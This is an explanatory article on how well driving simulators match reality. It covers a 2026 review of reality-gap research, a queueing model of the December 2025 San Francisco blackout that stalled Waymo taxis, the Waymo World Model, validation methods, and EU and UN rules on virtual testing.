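At the junction where the driverless car meets the van, the simulator needs realistic *sensors and physics*. Low sun has to dazzle the simulated camera as it would a real one, and the simulated car has to take as much road to stop as a real car. The simulator also needs realistic *behaviour*, so that the van driver hesitates, pushes in or gives way as real drivers do. Engineers who want a crash rate also need realistic *frequencies* of events. Finally, every simulation has a *boundary*, set by what engineers choose to include. Most simulations of a junction leave out the map supplier, the phone network, the taxi company's control room and the traffic three streets away.

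A simulated exchange can match orders exactly as a real one does, because the real one is also software, but the traders' behaviour is hard to calibrate. Behaviour is also the main problem in wargames, and nobody tries to make events occur in them as often as they would in reality.

Some of these errors are easier to find than others. An engineer can measure a real stopping distance on a test track in an afternoon. People can at least dispute an assumed frequency, such as one van driver in a thousand failing to give way. But if the engineers left something outside the simulation's boundary, like the shared cause in the example of the two agents, the simulator has no setting for anyone to correct.

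### What researchers have studied

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) searched for research since 2018 that measures or reduces the reality gap for automated driving, and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Their categories match the four kinds of realism only loosely, and a study can belong to several categories.

| Kind of realism | Closest topics among the 235 studies | Studies |
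|---|---|---|
| Sensors and physics | Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) | 105 |
| Sensors and physics | Steering, braking and acceleration | 37 |
| Behaviour | Surrounding traffic | 50 |
| Behaviour | Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | 12 |
| Frequencies | No topic of its own | – |
| Boundary | Communication networks | 3 |

Some traffic studies adjust simulated traffic to match recorded flows, but no category covers how often dangerous situations arise. Work on that frequency may exist under other names, since the search used terms like "reality gap" and "realism".

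The most common way to measure the gap is to compare a simulated case directly with a matching real one, which 132 studies did. In 130 studies, the comparison was of how well a driving system or one of its parts performed. Sixteen studies had no substantive evaluation.

A simulated image differs from a real one, which may change what the car does, and that may change whether it crashes. Researchers mostly measure the early steps in this sequence. Of the 235 studies, 107 measured sensor data or perception, 96 the car's behaviour or path, 37 its dynamics, and only 34 outcomes such as collisions, with three studies measuring all four.

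A more realistic image may not change how a simulated car behaves, while a small timing error can change the result of a test. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, with an obstacle 20 metres ahead. It stops 0.7 metres short of the obstacle if its computer takes 0.35 seconds to react, but hits it at about 13 kilometres per hour if the computer takes 0.45 seconds. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, 41 used generative methods to make images or scenes more realistic, and only two modelled computing delays.

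For comparison, 55 studies (23 per cent) used a reference in which the scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real. Fifty of these included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, though some of the vehicles were small-scale models. Another 49 studies used a reference with a real scene and real sensing but no vehicle control. Forty had no reference for the scene, sensing or vehicle control, and 14 used a simulation as the reference.

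Researchers often compare simulations with recordings, which are enough to check what a camera picks up but not how a van would react to the car under test.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars were designed to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, where everyone halts and takes turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

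Occasionally, though, a car sends a person a request to confirm its choice before it moves. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Police were directing traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

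Many Waymo taxis had stopped at junctions. Axios reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to have them removed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that pictures from that day showed some of the taxis blocking one another.

A simple model shows how cars that can cross a dark junction might still cause a jam. Suppose that N cars are in the blackout, that each drives for D minutes before it needs a confirmation, and that c people answer the requests, taking s minutes for each. If they keep up, a car waits about s minutes. If they can't, they answer c/s requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every Ns/c minutes. It spends D of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

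W = Ns/c − D.

The table assumes ten people, one minute per answer and 20 minutes of driving between requests. These figures are invented because Waymo's account doesn't include the real ones.

| Cars in the blackout | Wait for each answer | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | At most 1 |
| 100 | About 1 minute | 5 |
| 300 | 10 minutes | 100 |
| 600 | 40 minutes | 400 |

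An engineer who tests one car at a dark signal will see a one-minute wait every time. A small outage with 100 cars looks just as harmless, which fits Waymo's experience that the checks had worked before. Deployment feedback would have been falsely reassuring in this case, because the queue appears only when the blackout affects more than about 200 cars.

Cars that block one another can make the queue longer. If a blocked car also asks for help, D falls. With 300 cars, reducing D from 20 minutes to 10 doubles both the wait and the number of stationary cars. Smith speculates that companies may also sort and assign requests badly when there are more than their staff can handle. Someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo mentions only the backlog, but experts who spoke to Axios suspected another cause,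 a loss of phone service that cut the cars off from the people who could help them.

A simulator would need many cars, a control room with limited staff and perhaps a phone network to reproduce such a jam. More realistic images of traffic lights would not have helped. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the scenario was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Smith and Matthew Wansley, another legal scholar, had already called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Waymo doesn't say in its account whether it had ever simulated a large outage.

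Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the model, fewer requests mean a larger D. If D doubled to 40 minutes, 300 cars would have no queue, but with 600 cars, each car would still wait 20 minutes.

### Scenes that no car has recorded

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates the surroundings of a simulated car. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and creates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's fleet had already driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but the company wanted to test situations it had never observed, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant on the road.

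Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road, change the traffic signals or set how other road users behave. They can also rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone instead of giving way. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce broken images when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo reports that the World Model stays realistic and consistent in such cases, and shows videos of this. The announcement contains no measurements of how closely the generated scenes, or the car's behaviour in them, match reality.

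An engineer can use a convincing simulated elephant to find out whether the car slows for something large and unfamiliar. Even this test depends on whether the generated lidar data resemble what a real elephant would produce. Waymo can check the model against its own recordings of ordinary cars and pedestrians, but it presumably has very few recordings of elephants, or none.

Engineers choose the scenes, so their selection is no evidence of how often such events happen. Simulating a thousand tornadoes doesn't help anyone estimate how often a taxi will meet one. If the model chose the scenes itself, the mix would probably reflect what people like to film, and so include too many spectacular events.

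A realistic picture also doesn't show what other people would do. Either the engineers assume how the other drivers behave, or the model fills in their behaviour based on what it learned from other situations, which is a guess. Rerunning a recorded drive with a different decision has the same problem, and smooth images make the missing evidence easier to overlook.

Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a model of this type needs separate tests of new viewpoints, other road users' reactions, consistency over time and agreement between sensors, on data the developers did not use for training. Waymo could do much of this for everyday traffic by hiding the second half of recorded drives and comparing what the model generates with what happened. But once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, there is no recording to compare with the model's output.

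The World Model could easily simulate a dark traffic light for a car. But according to the announcement, it generates what the car's sensors would detect, so a simulation of the blackout would also need to include the control room and the rest of the fleet.

### Past incidents and near misses

Engineers can check a simulator by having it reproduce a real incident. Thirteen of the 235 studies dealt with the realism of crash scenarios. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Oladimeji and colleagues, for example, who reconstructed real crashes and compared the reconstructions with the original accidents. The weakness of this check is that engineers already know the outcome and can adjust the simulator until it appears, as economists can with a simulated flash crash.

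A harder test is to reproduce both an incident and a non-incident with the same settings. A simulator of Waymo's fleet should produce a jam in the 20 December outage and none in the smaller outages, using only staff numbers and request rates measured beforehand. If engineers have to change a setting between the two, the simulator is probably missing something. Passing this test shows only that the simulator contains the causes of past incidents. The next jam may have a different cause, such as a failed map update, and the cars will be running different software by then.

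Predictions are stronger evidence, because nobody can adjust a simulator to fit events that haven't happened yet. Crashes are too rare for this, but engineers can predict the number of near misses and then count them on the road. The crash rate is

P(crash) = P(near miss) × P(crash | near miss),

and the count tests only the first factor. Suppose that a simulator predicts 40 near misses per million miles and one crash for every 400 near misses. After a million miles the fleet has had 44 near misses, well within the range of chance. If one near miss in 40 really ends in a crash, the crash rate is ten times the predicted one, and there is still a 33 per cent chance that the fleet has not crashed yet. Only three of the 235 studies used near misses or safety distances as a measure, while 12 used the time remaining before a collision or something similar.

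Near misses may also give no warning of a crisis with a threshold. In the blackout model, cars in a 100-car outage wait no longer than usual, so an observer on the street would notice nothing odd. The workload in the control room would give a better warning, because staff there would already be busy about half the time. Engineers need to know in advance which quantity to watch, and a simulation would show them this only if it included the control room.

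### Track tests and second simulators

Engineers can run the same scenario in simulation and on a test track, then compare the results. If the car passes in simulation but fails on the track, Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result false confidence. A failure in simulation followed by a pass on the track is a false alarm. Suppose 200 paired runs turn out as follows.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
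|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 2 |
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 10 |

The simulator agrees with the track in 95 per cent of runs, but a simulator that passed every car would agree in 94 per cent. The share of real failures it missed, two of 12, is more informative. With so few failures, though, the true share could easily be 5 per cent or 40 per cent. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all four numbers and reporting cases close to the pass mark separately.

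Engineers can also use paired runs to correct a simulator instead of just grading it. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, which does this with a statistical technique called control variates. In its basic form, the estimate of a real average, such as the smallest gap to the vehicle in front, is

R − β(S_paired − S_all),

where R is the average on the track, S_paired is the simulated average for the same runs, and S_all is the simulated average over a much larger set. If the track runs happened to be unusually easy, S_paired shows this and the formula corrects for it. The factor β depends on how closely the two sets of results move together. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 track runs give about as precise an estimate as 526 would without the simulator. For crashes, however, 100 track runs without a single one give the engineers no correlation to measure.

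The track is also least realistic where a crisis depends on other people. Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the other traffic on a test track can consist of dummies or of artificial signals fed to the car's sensors. A track test can confirm how the car brakes, but engineers then script the van's behaviour as they do in the simulator, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of how real van drivers behave. A test track cannot hold 300 taxis and a third of San Francisco, but the safety expert Philip Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A drill with 30 cars and one person to answer them would have the same ratio of cars to staff as the 300-car case in the table, so it might reveal the queue.

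Comparing two independently built simulators can reveal mistakes in either one. Researchers have found that different simulators can produce different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that both can differ from reality. When their results disagree, at least one simulator must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the simulators may share a physics engine, a set of traffic recordings or an omission. For example, two simulators that each modelled only one car at a dark traffic signal would both have shown that it could cross, and both would have missed any failure involving several cars. If each simulator misses 20 per cent of real failures and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent are missed by both. If three quarters of each simulator's mistakes come from the same omission, at least 15 per cent are missed by both.

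### What regulators require

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. A manufacturer that relies on simulation for a fully automated vehicle has to show that its simulator is capable, accurate, correct, usable and fit for purpose. EUR-Lex has the full list of requirements in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that documents its data, assumptions and known limitations, and it must also

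- compare the simulation with reality on suitable measures, such as speeds or the moment when braking begins
- vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and calculate how uncertain this makes the results
- add safety margins that reflect this uncertainty.

The earlier braking example shows how a margin might work. The simulated car stopped 0.7 metres short of the obstacle. If the manufacturer knows the computer's reaction time only to within a tenth of a second, the stopping point is uncertain by 1.5 metres, so the manufacturer shouldn't count the run as a pass. The approval authority examines the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

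The regulation sets no figure for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, and must justify the tolerance. It must also use enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A manufacturer can argue that this holds for extreme scenarios but can hardly demonstrate it, because that would mean staging them for real.

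A United Nations forum on vehicle regulation has prepared two parallel versions of upcoming rules for the rest of the world. One is a global technical regulation, which China, the EU, Japan, the UK, the US and seven other parties established on 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each party decides through its own procedures whether and how to adopt it into national law, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

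The other version is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It is still a draft as of early December 2026 and can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News (2026) expected the new rules to take effect within about a month of the June meeting. The United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object in its formal notice of 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, they will be deemed to have adopted the regulation when that period ends, and it will enter into force the same day.

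Both versions require manufacturers to prove safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The central document is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Under the draft that Sidley describes, authorities judge whether the simulations are credible and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This could be useful for crises between agents, because if a manufacturer lists "one vehicle at a time" as a limitation, the authority can ask how several vehicles would interact.

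The UN rules set few fixed tests with pass marks and rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Regulators also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, they still had to agree on how to handle uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

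Monitoring could in principle correct a simulator that left something out. EU manufacturers must report every year on how their vehicles perform in use, and show that this is consistent with the pre-release assessment. But the EU regulation defines a critical occurrence as one that involves a collision, with an injury or significant damage. A hundred taxis that block an ambulance without touching anything wouldn't qualify. The manufacturer might still have to report the jam within a month if it changed the cars to fix what it recognised as a significant new safety problem.
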